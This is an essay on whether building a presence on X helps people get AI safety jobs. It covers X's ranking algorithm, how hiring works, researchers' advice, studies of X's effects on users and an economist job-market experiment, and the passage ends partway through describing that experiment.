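# Building a presence on X (Twitter) as a career strategy in AI safety

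## How AI researchers use X and how AI safety organisations hire

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its developers never intended. People who want to work in the field get conflicting advice about X, the social network called Twitter until 2023. Some researchers and career advisers recommend publishing work there and talking with people in the field, because this can bring recruiters' messages, collaborators and invitations. Others recommend staying off it because they think it distracts people and harms their judgement.

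A large share of people in the AI field talk to each other on X. AI safety organisations hire through several routes, and only some of these require someone to have heard of the applicant.

### The AI field on X

In September 2026, Axios described X in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* as having stayed relevant by becoming more niche. New models, research papers, demos, hiring moves and resignations circulate there in real time, and the people involved sometimes break the news before the press does. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a 2025 post on X. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened an account in July 2026, and researchers at Chinese labs use the site to reach readers abroad. People who want a moratorium on advanced AI argue there with lab staff who want to build it faster, advocates of open models, and sceptics who think language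 models are a dead end.

X has fewer daily mobile users than Threads, Meta's competing network. Axios cites figures from the analytics firm Similarweb for January 2026 that put X at 125 million and Threads at 141.5 million. AI enthusiasts are a tiny share of X's users. For a job seeker, though, the total matters far less than whether the few people who hire, mentor or recommend in their part of the field read X, and Axios has no figures on that. Its account is good evidence that many prominent AI researchers use X, but much weaker evidence that, say, the person who runs recruitment at a policy think tank does.

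AI researchers were already an influential group on Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the people in the AI race that followed already knew each other there. They probably stayed when rival networks appeared because each of them would have had to leave the others behind.

The most extreme recent example of reach is the thread (a series of linked posts) in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, warned that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million views the next day, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million a day later. Two of Coxon's colleagues helped the thread spread. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with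 him and personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, while Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, replied with his own thread. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* describes him as an obscure researcher who became a known critic of the industry overnight.

This case is a poor model for a career. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The post's reach and the political mood were new. Coxon also had more to offer than a newcomer, such as a student who summarises an interpretability paper in six posts. He was an insider at the company he was criticising, he left two months before his equity would have vested, and senior colleagues publicly confirmed parts of his account. Nor do 150 million views translate into job prospects, since almost none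 of the viewers hire anyone. The case does show how quickly a little-known person's post can spread beyond its original circle once better-known people respond to it.

### How a post travels

A post on X first reaches its author's followers. Each user has two timelines: "Following", which shows only posts from accounts the user has chosen, and "For you", which mixes those with recommended posts from strangers. Users can repost a post unchanged or quote it with a comment, so a quote-post from a well-known researcher can show a stranger's thread to that researcher's followers. Users can also share posts by direct message, which leaves no public trace, and a recruiter or collaborator might make first contact that way.

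X's help pages list three things that can move a reply higher under a post: the original author has answered it, the reader follows the person who wrote it, or the person who wrote it pays for Premium. A newcomer with few followers who replies to a famous researcher therefore depends heavily on the researcher answering.

Most of the rest is ranking. According to X's *Our approach to recommendations*, users write over 500 million posts a day, and the company has to pick a few dozen for each visit. X (2026) sets out the procedure in documentation published alongside its code. When a user opens the "For you" timeline, the system collects recent posts from the accounts they follow. It also searches the whole site for posts from strangers, turning the user's past behaviour and every post into lists of numbers and taking the posts whose numbers match best. Filters remove duplicates, old posts,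 posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts. Then a model adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. They include liking it, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, clicking through to the author's profile, following the author, and blocking or reporting the author. The score is a weighted sum:

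score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, and shows the highest-scoring posts.

X released more of its code in August 2026, as Social Media Today reported. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of that release, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of likes a post already has. Suppose the model gives a reader a 10 percent chance of liking a thread and a 2 percent chance of replying. The like adds 0.05 to the score and the reply adds 0.10, so the reply counts for twice as much even though it is less likely. A 0.1 percent chance that the reader reports the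 post would subtract 0.234, more than cancelling both.

Some of the details matter a lot to people with few followers. In JOPR's reading, the system multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. It also keeps a trial slot, around fifteenth in the timeline, for a post that few people have seen by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. This last rule follows a change that Nikita Bier of X announced in July 2026, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. Together, these rules seem to favour small groups whose members already talk to each other, such as the AI safety community. A newcomer probably gains more from fifty mutual followers in the field than from several hundred followers outside it whom they don't follow back.

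Commenting under every prominent account, the obvious shortcut, can also bring penalties. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the code that X released in early December 2026, describes automatic labels that restrict replies for 30 days. One covers replies posted within seconds under a stranger's post, and another covers text that looks machine-written. An exchange in which someone replies and the author answers does not trigger these labels.

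The exact numbers are a poor basis for a plan, though, because JOPR and Mick are third parties who went through the code with the help of AI models, and X keeps changing the code. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December by Mick's count, and the limit for the small-author trial had risen to 50,000 followers. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two further changes to the recommendations on 20 October. Tips about the best format or hour for a post can become outdated within weeks.

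The basic design has changed less. X ranks posts using fifteen predictions of how users will react. None of these concerns whether a claim is true or whether its author does careful work, which is part of what critics of the platform object to. Mick says the "For you" timeline drops a post after 48 hours, while JOPR finds that the limit depends on how the system found the post. A thread gets a few days at most, but a year later a hiring manager can still find the paper or write-up it links to.

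### How people get AI safety jobs

AI safety has an unusual number of entry routes for a field of its size. Many people start with a fellowship, a temporary programme in which participants work on a concrete project and get feedback. Fellowships often lead to jobs, partly because people in the field can then vouch for the participants' work. They mostly serve researchers and policy people, so someone whose strength is operations or management may do better to apply directly for a full-time post.

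Other people come in through a referral from someone the employer trusts. An organisation may have to sort through thousands of CVs, and a recommendation saves it time. Even a weak recommendation, such as "we had a good chat at a conference", shows an employer that the candidate is thoughtful and knows the issues. Still, plenty of people get their jobs through cold applications, with no prior contact.

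Whatever the route, an applicant usually passes through several stages, and being known is worth very different amounts at each.

Employers occasionally come across a person's project or writing and invite them to apply. A presence on X, meaning an account that people in the field recognise, could plausibly help most at this stage, because employers cannot invite someone they have not come across, on X or elsewhere. X can also help people find openings. Some positions are open for only a couple of weeks, and a person who follows the right accounts may hear of them in time, though an email alert from a job board does the same with less effort.

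The next stage is the first screen, where a hiring manager may have only a few minutes for each application. A recognisable name can help, as can a referral from someone who knows the applicant from online discussion. A link to finished work can also help, even if nobody has seen it before. A serious response to one of the organisation's own papers shows that the applicant knows what the organisation does, and the hiring manager can read it without using X.

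The next stage is often a work test, a sample task that the employer sets and in many cases pays for. Many AI safety organisations have graders mark these tests without seeing names, in order to find good candidates they didn't already know about. A following should therefore make no difference at this stage, although in a small field a grader might recognise an argument that a candidate has already made in public. Reading the field's debates on X could also make someone better at the test, but so could other reading that adds to their knowledge.

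Candidates are no longer anonymous at the interview stage. Interviewers want to see that a candidate understands the main risks, has views about them, and understands how the organisation hopes to help. Years of public discussion can be good practice for this, but they can also leave posts for the interviewer to read beforehand, not all of which will flatter the candidate.

The value of being known depends on where a person's applications fail. If they never hear back after the first screen, a referral or a visible project might help. Someone who keeps reaching the work test and failing it needs to get better at the work, and having more followers won't change the result. People can also become known through conferences, local meetups, well-aimed cold emails or a move to San Francisco, London or Washington, often through longer conversations than replies on X allow.

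### Working in public, posting on X and spending time on X

Much of the disagreement about X comes from running together activities that a person can take up separately.

In a survey about hiring, the leaders of 38 AI safety organisations urged applicants to work in public, which means publishing projects, write-ups and comments where others can see them. Applicants can do this without an X account by using a code repository, a personal blog, or LessWrong and the EA Forum, two long-form discussion sites where much AI safety research and career advice appears.

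Posting public work on X, or a summary of it, may help more people in the field find it, and sooner, through the followers, quote-posts and ranking described above. Someone could write one thread for each finished paper, answer the replies that evening, and close the site until the next paper.

Many people spend hours a week on X reading the feed, following arguments and joining in, but they never post any work, so employers have nothing to look at.

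People who recommend X tend to be thinking of sharing published work, while those who warn against it are mostly thinking of the hours spent in the feed. Both could be right, so advice to "be on Twitter" or "quit Twitter" is unclear unless the adviser says which activity they mean. However, some of the benefit of posting depends on spending time on the site. X gives extra weight to posts between people who follow each other and are likely to reply, and people rarely follow back an account that only announces its own papers. A researcher who posts but never reads can therefore expect less reach than one who joins the conversation.

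## The case for posting research on X

Most people who recommend X as a career move recommend it mildly, as one of several places to be visible. They more strongly recommend publishing work somewhere, whether or not it is on X.

An adviser at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has talked with hundreds of people who want to work on AI risk and tells them to work in public. The adviser has seen fairly new researchers get noticed for interesting writing online or for "a thoughtful Twitter presence", but warns that neither guarantees a full-time job. People in the field may also answer good-faith questions on X, LessWrong or the EA Forum, and early feedback can save someone months on a project that was never going to work.

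80,000 Hours recently hired someone who had worked in public. He had noticed a gap in the field and built a platform that matches people with AI safety jobs. When 80,000 Hours began building tools for its own job board, someone in its network who knew about the project suggested talking to him, and he got an offer after several rounds of assessment. The adviser who described the hire didn't mention X.

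80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, which summarises answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, does not single out X either. The leaders urged applicants to publish their outputs, and the summary lists projects, blogs, posts, comments and videos. "Posts" could include posts on X, but it could equally mean posts on LessWrong. The reasoning is that employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. A thread can show some of this, though a finished project shows more. The leaders also recommended going to events, especially for people who want to work in Washington.

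Neel Nanda runs the team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and has supervised about 50 junior researchers. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he called Twitter one of the main ways that machine learning researchers communicate their work, "for better or for worse". He considers public research the best credential a newcomer can have. A good paper, he says, counts for as much from an independent researcher as from a student at a prestigious lab, so long as people have enough time to realise that it's good. Posting about a paper could help it get that time, because busy people never look at most papers.

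In the same interview, Nanda recommends maximising your "luck surface area", which means creating as many chances as possible for good opportunities to come your way. None of his examples involve X, though the advice seems to apply to it. He talks about getting to know people and saying yes to things. He once wrote a blog post every day for a month, which produced some of the public writing that helped build his field and led to him meeting his partner. He also filmed himself reading through a well-known interpretability paper for three hours and put the unedited video on YouTube, where it got about 30,000 views.

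### How a post could lead to a job

Posting could help someone's career in several ways, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

People in AI safety do find papers on X. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that he keeps up with new papers through Twitter, Slack, and whatever his colleagues send him. He recommends two accounts, Aran Komatsuzaki and AK, for papers on language models. When a paper is only loosely related to his work, he usually reads just the title, abstract, and first figure. A good thread contains about that much, so a reader like Perez can get most of what he wants from such a paper without opening it. He also thinks reading papers is generally worth less than running experiments, so even an excellent thread would get little of his time.

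Nanda estimates that 95 percent of people never get past the first post of a thread, so he thinks that post has to contain the paper's whole story in about 280 characters. It should include a sentence on why the problem matters and some keywords that readers will recognise, but no unfamiliar jargon. He would leave out the link to the paper, and he thinks a screenshot of the title and abstract is too boring for anyone to read. He also advises against X's longer post format because people won't click to expand it.

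The first post also needs one striking figure that makes sense with little context. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda suggests designing a paper's opening diagram to catch people's eye as the first image in a thread. He did this with his paper on grokking, where a neural network suddenly learns the general rule long after memorising its training examples. The diagram explaining the network's algorithm was both the paper's first figure and the thread's first image.

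Nanda distinguishes this from hype, though he admits that the two can look alike and that hype is useful. He argues against hype partly because it can hurt a researcher's career. Experienced researchers can usually tell when a paper has been oversold, they think less of its authors afterwards, and they often decide whom to hire or supervise. He therefore wants important limitations in the abstract, where people will see them. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to fit the whole story into a 280-character first post. An author who follows both pieces of advice will probably have to put the main limitation in the second post, which Nanda estimates one reader in twenty will see.

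Replying to other people's threads is an easier way to get noticed, since it doesn't require a finished paper. A good question can show the thread's author that the person asking understands the work. First-person accounts of this leading to a job in AI safety are hard to find, and the closest evidence is what Nanda says about cold emails. He gets more than he can answer, but a reasonable question that he doesn't normally get will catch his attention, as will credentials or a good idea for extending one of his papers. There is no obvious reason why the same question would impress him less on X, where other researchers can read it too.

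Nanda also recommends writing to less prominent researchers. The first author of a paper, or someone who joined a team in the past six months, has more free time than the team's leader and can often give equally useful advice. This probably applies even more strongly on X, because a newcomer's reply needs an answer from the author to be seen, and a junior researcher whose thread has four replies is far more likely to answer them all than a famous one with four hundred.

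The best description of using direct messages comes from a scientist outside AI who spent half an hour a day on an account devoted almost entirely to research. Direct messages helped this scientist contact two others whose work related to a manuscript in progress. This is a real but modest benefit, and it falls short of a joint paper.

A larger claim comes from a Twitter user in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and overlaps heavily with AI safety. He had about 3,000 followers and credited the site with two job offers, several close friends and an interview with the economist Bryan Caplan. He didn't describe the jobs or how the offers came about. He also posted often, so his experience is weak evidence of what someone could expect from posting a thread every few months.

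A quote-post from a senior researcher could plausibly do more than any of these. It extends the work's reach and shows the researcher's followers that someone whose judgement they trust thought it worth sharing. But there seems to be no detailed first-person account from AI safety of a quote-post leading to an interview or an offer. The best evidence on the effect of these quote-posts comes from an experiment on the job market for economists.

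Accounts of recruiters making first contact on X are also scarce, but employers do advertise there. In *ML Job Interviews*, Sapora (2026) describes a search for research jobs after a machine learning PhD that ended with offers from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta, among others. Many companies advertise roles on LinkedIn and X, and for some internships the only way to apply is through a form linked from a post. Sapora advises following people at the companies one wants to join to avoid missing these openings. This doesn't require posting anything.

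Sapora attributes the interviews to papers and work experience, and estimates that getting regular callbacks from top labs takes roughly three first-author papers and at least one internship or industry job. Personal contact helped with Anthropic, which didn't respond until a former colleague who had recently joined the company referred Sapora. For another role, the hiring manager had invited people on X to email him, but Sapora got an interview without doing so.

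Keller Jordan's career shows how difficult it can be to separate the effect of posting on X from that of the work. Jordan, now a researcher at OpenAI, helped create Muon, a method for training neural networks that has become a serious rival to Adam, the standard method for the past decade. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), Muon came out of an open competition. Andrej Karpathy had released the code for a small language model and challenged people to train it as simply and efficiently as they could. Posts about an entry like this can spread quickly among the right people, but anyone who doubted the entry could also run the code. Most newcomers' threads lack evidence that convincing.

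The case for posting research on X is plausible, but there are few documented examples, and people who posted for two years without hearing from anyone are unlikely to write about it.

### What one researcher's numbers show

Early in 2022, Jason Wei, a language model researcher then at Google, decided that being a good researcher also meant communicating ideas well and persuading others to engage with them. In AI, he thought, much of this happened on Twitter, where people discussed papers, heard about jobs and met collaborators. He had just read a book on how people become experts through practice, so as he built a presence there, he tracked his performance in a spreadsheet.

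Wei's *Some observations from tracking Twitter* reports that he went from 378 followers on 20 February 2022 to 23,600 on 7 May 2023. He logged 83 posts in that time, or roughly one every five days. For each, he recorded his follower count before posting and 24 hours later, along with the number of likes. The log covers every post he had put some thought into, but not replies or spontaneous quote-posts.

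About 12,500 of the new followers arrived within a day of a logged post, and 8,100 of those came from ten posts. The other 73 posts brought in 4,400, an average of about 60 each. More than a third of the 12,500 came from the top two posts, in which Wei announced that he was joining OpenAI and that he had become a research scientist at Google.

Wei also compared new followers with likes for six of his posts:

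| Subject of the post | New followers | Likes | New followers per like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining OpenAI | 3,500 | 3,300 | 1.06 |
| Becoming a research scientist at Google | 1,300 | 1,700 | 0.76 |
| New Year's resolution for 2023 | 412 | 631 | 0.65 |
| Chinese proverbs in AI | 289 | 2,200 | 0.13 |
| Joke about Mountain View | 64 | 904 | 0.07 |
| Meme about prompting | 85 | 1,200 | 0.07 |

(Elsewhere in the same write-up he gives the second announcement 1,200 new followers.)

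Wei's jokes and memes got plenty of likes but brought him hardly any followers. People followed him when they learned something about him, especially that he had a new job. So the clearest effect in the log is that new jobs brought him followers, while a job seeker hopes for the reverse. Wei's earlier posts may still have helped him get to OpenAI, but the log only counts followers and likes, so we can't tell from it who contacted him or why.

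Wei also had advantages that most newcomers lack. He already worked at Google, and in January 2022, the month before the log begins, he was the first author of a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper became one of the best known in the field. A student who posts as often should expect far slower growth.

Some of Wei's other findings are probably more useful to a beginner. Before each post, he predicted how many likes and followers it would bring, and his predictions were only slightly better than useless. When his following had quadrupled, his posts got fewer than four times as many likes. But as his account grew, a larger share of his new followers came without a recent post, from 41 percent between 378 and 6,900 followers to 61 percent between 16,100 and 23,500. Well-known accounts seem to keep growing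 between posts, though a researcher whose papers were becoming more famous would see the same pattern.

Wei concluded that he had been going about the exercise the wrong way. He had begun to spend his free moments thinking up jokes and clever posts that would get likes, but the posts that got the most likes weren't reliably the most thoughtful or informative. This was a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He stopped tracking, resolved to look less at likes and new followers, and set out to write posts that were insightful and useful to others. He stayed on the site and still thought that communicating was part of a researcher's job.

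### Posting when there is something to report

The more moderate advice on the EA Forum is that whether to use X depends on what a person wants from it. X may be unusually good for building a network among AI researchers, or for trying out half-formed ideas and getting quick feedback. But people who mainly want to keep up with safety papers can read a newsletter, which is less addictive and often explains the papers better.

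People who want to meet particular researchers may not need to build a following first. They can reply to or message those researchers, which might take very little time. An organisation that wants potential applicants to hear about it can post its work as it comes out. Even someone who wants to lead the public conversation about their organisation's work could probably do so with a few posts a day.

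The same advice is to post when there is something important to report, or when posting gives a person energy, and not to set aside working hours for it. How much response a post gets is partly luck. One user said they spent a couple of hours on posts about a subject they found really interesting and got almost no response. A researcher whose thread gets as little response still has the paper, but someone who spent those hours writing posts instead of doing research has nothing else to show for them.

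This advice also suggests not worrying much about saying something foolish. It treats a post's effect on the reputation of effective altruism as the product of the account's size, how closely people associate the account with the movement, how easy the post is to understand, and what it says. An account with fewer than 500 followers is therefore unlikely to do much damage or much good, so a newcomer with 200 followers will usually get more from asking a paper's first author one well-chosen question than from a month of posts addressed to nobody in particular.

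## The case for staying off X

Some people advise against using X because they think it makes people worse at thinking, and others because they think it takes time and attention away from research. A limit of ten minutes a day can address the concern about time, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks even brief use is harmful.

### The effect on thinking

One of the strongest warnings came in reply to *Two easy things that maybe Just Work to improve AI discourse*, a June 2024 post by Bird Concept, a frequent LessWrong contributor, that encouraged readers to join the debate about AI on X. The post's goal was to influence public debate, which takes far more effort than looking for a job. People have to keep arguing with strangers for as long as the debate lasts, while a job seeker mainly needs a few dozen people to see their work.

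One commenter argued that people shouldn't use X at all. In their view, X gets people to seek social approval in a fast loop, since they find out within minutes whether others approve of each post. The commenter believed that regular readers eventually start to think in posts, and that their thoughts become short, vague, reactive and more concerned with status. Readers also become "conflict-theoretic", treating disagreements as fights between two sides instead of working out together what is true. The commenter thought LessWrong users had badly underestimated these effects, and that alignment researchers had the most to lose because their work depends so heavily on clear thinking.

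This claim is about harm to a person's ability to form accurate and independent views. The commenter cited no evidence for it, but other LessWrong users had noticed similar things. One had blocked X for more than half of the previous two years. When this person looked up people they respected, they often found them arguing against uninteresting positions, with opponents who seemed to have picked a side for political reasons. Another user thought AI safety people were unusually vulnerable. In this user's view, the community had mostly ignored earlier culture-war arguments, but its members care a lot about the AI debate and what outsiders think of it, so they find provocations harder to ignore.

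One regular X user also complained that discussions there of whether AI threatens humanity tended to be about which tribe a person belonged to, such as doomers, accelerationists or techno-optimists. In response, this user drew up a chart of more concrete questions and encouraged other regulars to share their own versions, which is at least some evidence that people can use X without accepting the habits common there.

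The most optimistic reply to the original warning was that people would be fine as long as X didn't become their main social life. They could write long pieces elsewhere, repost old ones, and stay reasonable when their opponents were nasty. This may well be a good way to win over an audience, but it doesn't really answer the objection, since someone could be polite on X for years and still end up with shorter, more reactive thoughts.

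Another reader pointed out that few of the people reading the exchange were alignment researchers. Many of the others already used X or had spare time they wouldn't otherwise spend on anything important, and they had previously had few ways to help with AI safety. The objector replied that the main issue was X's effect on habits of thinking, rather than time. It would harm these people's thinking too, and influence on X was very unlikely to be worth that. A commenter who avoids X for the same reason was less strict about people who work in policy, advising them only to use discretion, presumably because following public arguments is part of their job.

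In the reply most relevant to careers, someone asked about people who think and write offline and use X only to share the result. The objector conceded that this was "not as bad", because it lacks the rapid back-and-forth that makes most use of X rewarding. So even the person who advised against any use of X would object much less to a researcher who posts a thread about a finished paper and then leaves.

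### Time and attention

A writer on the EA Forum who used to work in product growth, which means getting more people to use a product, says the golden rule there was to make users feel something instantly and let them share it with very little effort. The writer argues that effective altruism requires people to slow down and work through difficult questions, so its ideas tend to go viral only once someone has compressed them into a provocative soundbite. Researchers then spend hours in long threads correcting bad-faith readings of their work, which the writer considers a terrible use of their time. The writer doesn't think it's realistic for everyone to delete their accounts, and wonders whether specialist communicators could do the explaining instead.

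Being misread is mostly a problem for established researchers, because few people will see a thread by someone with 200 followers. But X can take more time when a post succeeds. A newcomer who plans to spend an evening on a thread may spend the rest of the week defending it if it spreads widely.

X may do more harm by breaking concentration than by taking up time. A columnist in the New Statesman (2021) admits to scrolling through X first thing in the morning, still half asleep, and suspects that users get addicted to its negativity. The article quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who describes such digital toys as "thrumming, shiny knots of distraction pulling at our attention and manipulating our moods". Newport's book *Deep Work* is about protecting long stretches of undistracted concentration on demanding tasks. If he is right about how much these stretches matter, the timing of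 X use matters a lot too. An hour in the evening might interrupt nothing, but twelve five-minute visits could ruin a day of debugging an experiment.

Posting can take up attention even when someone isn't on the site, as Jason Wei found while he was tracking his likes.

Some people who left X describe a large improvement. An EA Forum user who quit in early 2021 says their life got better immediately and that their rare visits since then have left them feeling frazzled. They agree with the journalist Ezra Klein, who mostly stopped posting in 2022 and worries that short posts get people used to novelty and simplicity. These accounts have the same weakness as those of people who credit X with their jobs, because people who noticed no difference rarely write about it.

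### What studies of X's users have found

Three studies of how X affects its users' moods and political opinions are relevant to the claims above. However, all three used data collected by 2023, before X adopted its current ranking system, and none focused specifically on researchers.

Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024), in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, sent 252 American users five short surveys a day for a week between March and June 2021 and received 6,218 responses. Participants reported whether they had used X in the past half hour and how they felt. The researchers could compare each person with themselves at other times, which rules out, for example, the explanation that angrier people use X more. The table gives the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers usually vary. A change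 of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 54th.

| Feeling | Change when the person had just used X |
|---|---|
| Boredom | +0.22 SD |
| Outrage (anger, disgust and repulsion) | +0.19 SD |
| Sense of belonging | +0.11 SD |
| Political polarisation (gap in warmth towards the two parties) | +0.03 SD |
| Well-being | −0.10 SD |
| Anxiety | No clear change |

For comparison, people's well-being was 0.15 SD higher when they had just talked to someone in person. So the changes are small, but not trivial for something people do several times a day. They also varied a lot, and many participants felt better after using X.

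The study's main weakness is that it can't show what causes what. People may get bored because they are on X, or open X because they are bored. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also surveyed only active users, so their sample left out anyone whom X had made miserable enough to leave.

In the study, scrolling through the feed was associated with lower well-being (−0.08 SD), while replying to others was associated with a greater sense of belonging (+0.23 SD). The second result seems to favor using X to talk to others in one's field, though someone making the LessWrong argument could reply that a sense of belonging is the social approval they were worried about. Participants reported more outrage when they went to X for information (+0.14 SD), which is a mild warning to anyone who plans to follow AI news there. The study provides almost no evidence about people who visit mainly to post a paper,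 because participants said they were promoting themselves or their work in only 2 percent of the surveys in which they had used X.

The second study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), examined which posts X's ranking system shows people. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each of them. One set was the first ten posts the ranking system would have shown that person, and the other was the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, without being told which set each came from.

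The posts X picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological set (0.47 SD), and the gap was larger among political posts (0.75 SD). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD each). Readers felt angrier after reading them, though also slightly happier, and thought worse of the other side. They rated the political posts X picked 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones, although across all subjects they preferred X's choices very slightly (0.06 SD).

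This supports part of the LessWrong complaint. The ranking system of the time showed people more angry and tribal posts than they had chosen to see by following certain accounts. A feed full of interpretability researchers probably contains less party politics than the average American's, but AI safety has its own opposing camps, and a system that ranks posts by predicted replies and quote-posts could easily favour fights between them.

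Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so posts by which ones the person said they wanted, and the resulting feed was less angry and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If the same is true of disputes about AI, a researcher who carefully curates their feed may end up with one that is more pleasant and more one-sided.

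The strongest evidence that the feed changes what people believe comes from a randomised experiment in the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on a combined index of all the questions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Neither their party allegiance nor their dislike of the other party changed detectably.

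People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm affects whom people follow. Among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account at the end, against 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one, and people keep following such accounts after they turn the algorithm off. Nobody in the experiment switched to the algorithmic feed and then back, so any lasting effect is inferred from two different groups, although Nature Asia's press summary describes effects that persist after users return to a chronological feed. Still, the results suggest that a researcher who has used "For you" for years should review the accounts they follow as well as switching to the chronological feed.

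The experiment found no effect on well-being in either direction. This doesn't contradict the survey study, because the experiment compared two kinds of feed among people who all kept using X. It didn't test whether people would be happier without X.

None of the three studies measured research quality, concentration or the ability to reason. The evidence makes it plausible that X's feed makes people somewhat angrier and can change their opinions, which is a real epistemic harm. But it falls well short of showing that X damages a researcher's ability to think. Testing that would take something like an experiment in which half of a group of researchers stayed off X for six months and reviewers graded everyone's work without knowing who had stayed off. Until someone runs it, a researcher who notices that they have started composing replies in their head while away from X probably has better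 evidence about their own case than these studies can provide.

### Reputation

Posts can also put people off. The law professor Eric Posner asserts in *Twenty Theses about Twitter* that users damage the image they cultivate offline without realising it. This is an aphorism and can't be true of everyone, since some people's posts are more impressive than their conversation. But he seems right that users don't notice the damage, because a hiring manager who dislikes an applicant's posts will rarely tell them.

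Posts also stay searchable for years. In a LessWrong argument about two people's manners on X, a participant searched about 80,000 posts by one of them for a particular swear word and found only one use that wasn't a quotation. The record helped that person, as it can help anyone who has been consistently decent. Well-documented cases of someone losing an AI safety job over a post are hard to find, so the risk of old posts hurting a career is probably small for people who mostly post about their research. The risk is larger for people who join fights between camps, because they may later want to work with someone on the other side.

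### Posting without reading the feed

One compromise is to post finished work on X and answer replies without reading the feed. This avoids the scrolling that was associated with lower well-being, most of the algorithmically selected posts, and nearly all of the lost time.

Posting often on X takes substantial time, even for people who keep their reading to a minimum. Justin Skycak, who writes about learning mathematics, explains in *Q&A: How I Find Time To Tweet* that he spends 30 to 60 minutes a day on X, mostly producing posts. He draws heavily on things he has already written, and when he scrolls, he is looking for something to quote-post within a minute or two. This efficient routine still adds up to 180 to 365 hours a year, or roughly four and a half to nine working weeks. A junior researcher could run a small project in that time, whereas posting one thread per paper would take a few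 hours a year.

Researchers can also post the same content in several places. A LessWrong question, *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people only posted on X*, suggests copying X posts to LessWrong's section for short notes. It cites the writer Molly White, who runs her own feed of short posts and sends each one to X, Bluesky and Mastodon at once. Posting in several places helps job seekers reach people in the field who refuse to use X, a few of whom may be hiring.

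The compromise reduces reach somewhat, and the objector's concession applied only to posting without conversation. Answering questions under one's own thread falls between that and arguing with strangers. Discussing with another researcher why an experiment used a particular baseline is still back-and-forth, and it may bring a small rush of approval, but it also resembles the conversation after a good talk. It seems much less likely to worsen anyone's thinking than an argument with a stranger about whether they are a doomer.

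## Evidence on whether posting leads to job offers

Most of the evidence that X helps people get jobs comes from people who posted there and later got one. More of these accounts wouldn't settle whether posting helped, because people whose posts led to nothing rarely write about it, and because good researchers tend to attract both followers and job offers. Followers and offers would therefore be correlated even if no employer looked at X.

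Comparing the offer rates of people who post and people who don't can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to work in AI safety, and posting on X has no effect on their chances. 200 are strong candidates, half of whom will get an offer. The other 800 are weaker, and one in twenty will get an offer. Strong candidates have more to post about, so 60 percent of them post, against 20 percent of the rest. That makes 280 people who post, of whom 68 get offers, or 24 percent. Of the 720 who don't post, 72 get offers, or 10 percent. Posting seems to more than double a person's chances, but the difference arises only because strong candidates are more likely to post.

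Suppose half of the successful posters write about their experience, but only one in twenty of the unsuccessful ones do. A newcomer looking for advice would find 34 success stories and about 11 failure stories, even though three-quarters of the people who posted got no offer.

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing at random whose work gets promoted and then asking everyone what happened. The only such experiment to measure job offers seems to be one on economists.

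### The experiment on economists

New PhD economists look for academic jobs in a yearly season, each with a "job market paper" to show what they can do. A hiring committee reads hundreds of applications, interviews perhaps 20 or 30 people, and invites a few for a flyout, a visit to the department for a full round of interviews.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, tested whether a quote-post from an established economist helps a candidate in this process. In the 2022–23 season, they posted candidates' papers from an X account they had created for the purpose, which gained more than 2,000 followers. They also recruited 80 economists, with a median of 13,450 followers, to quote-post some of the papers.

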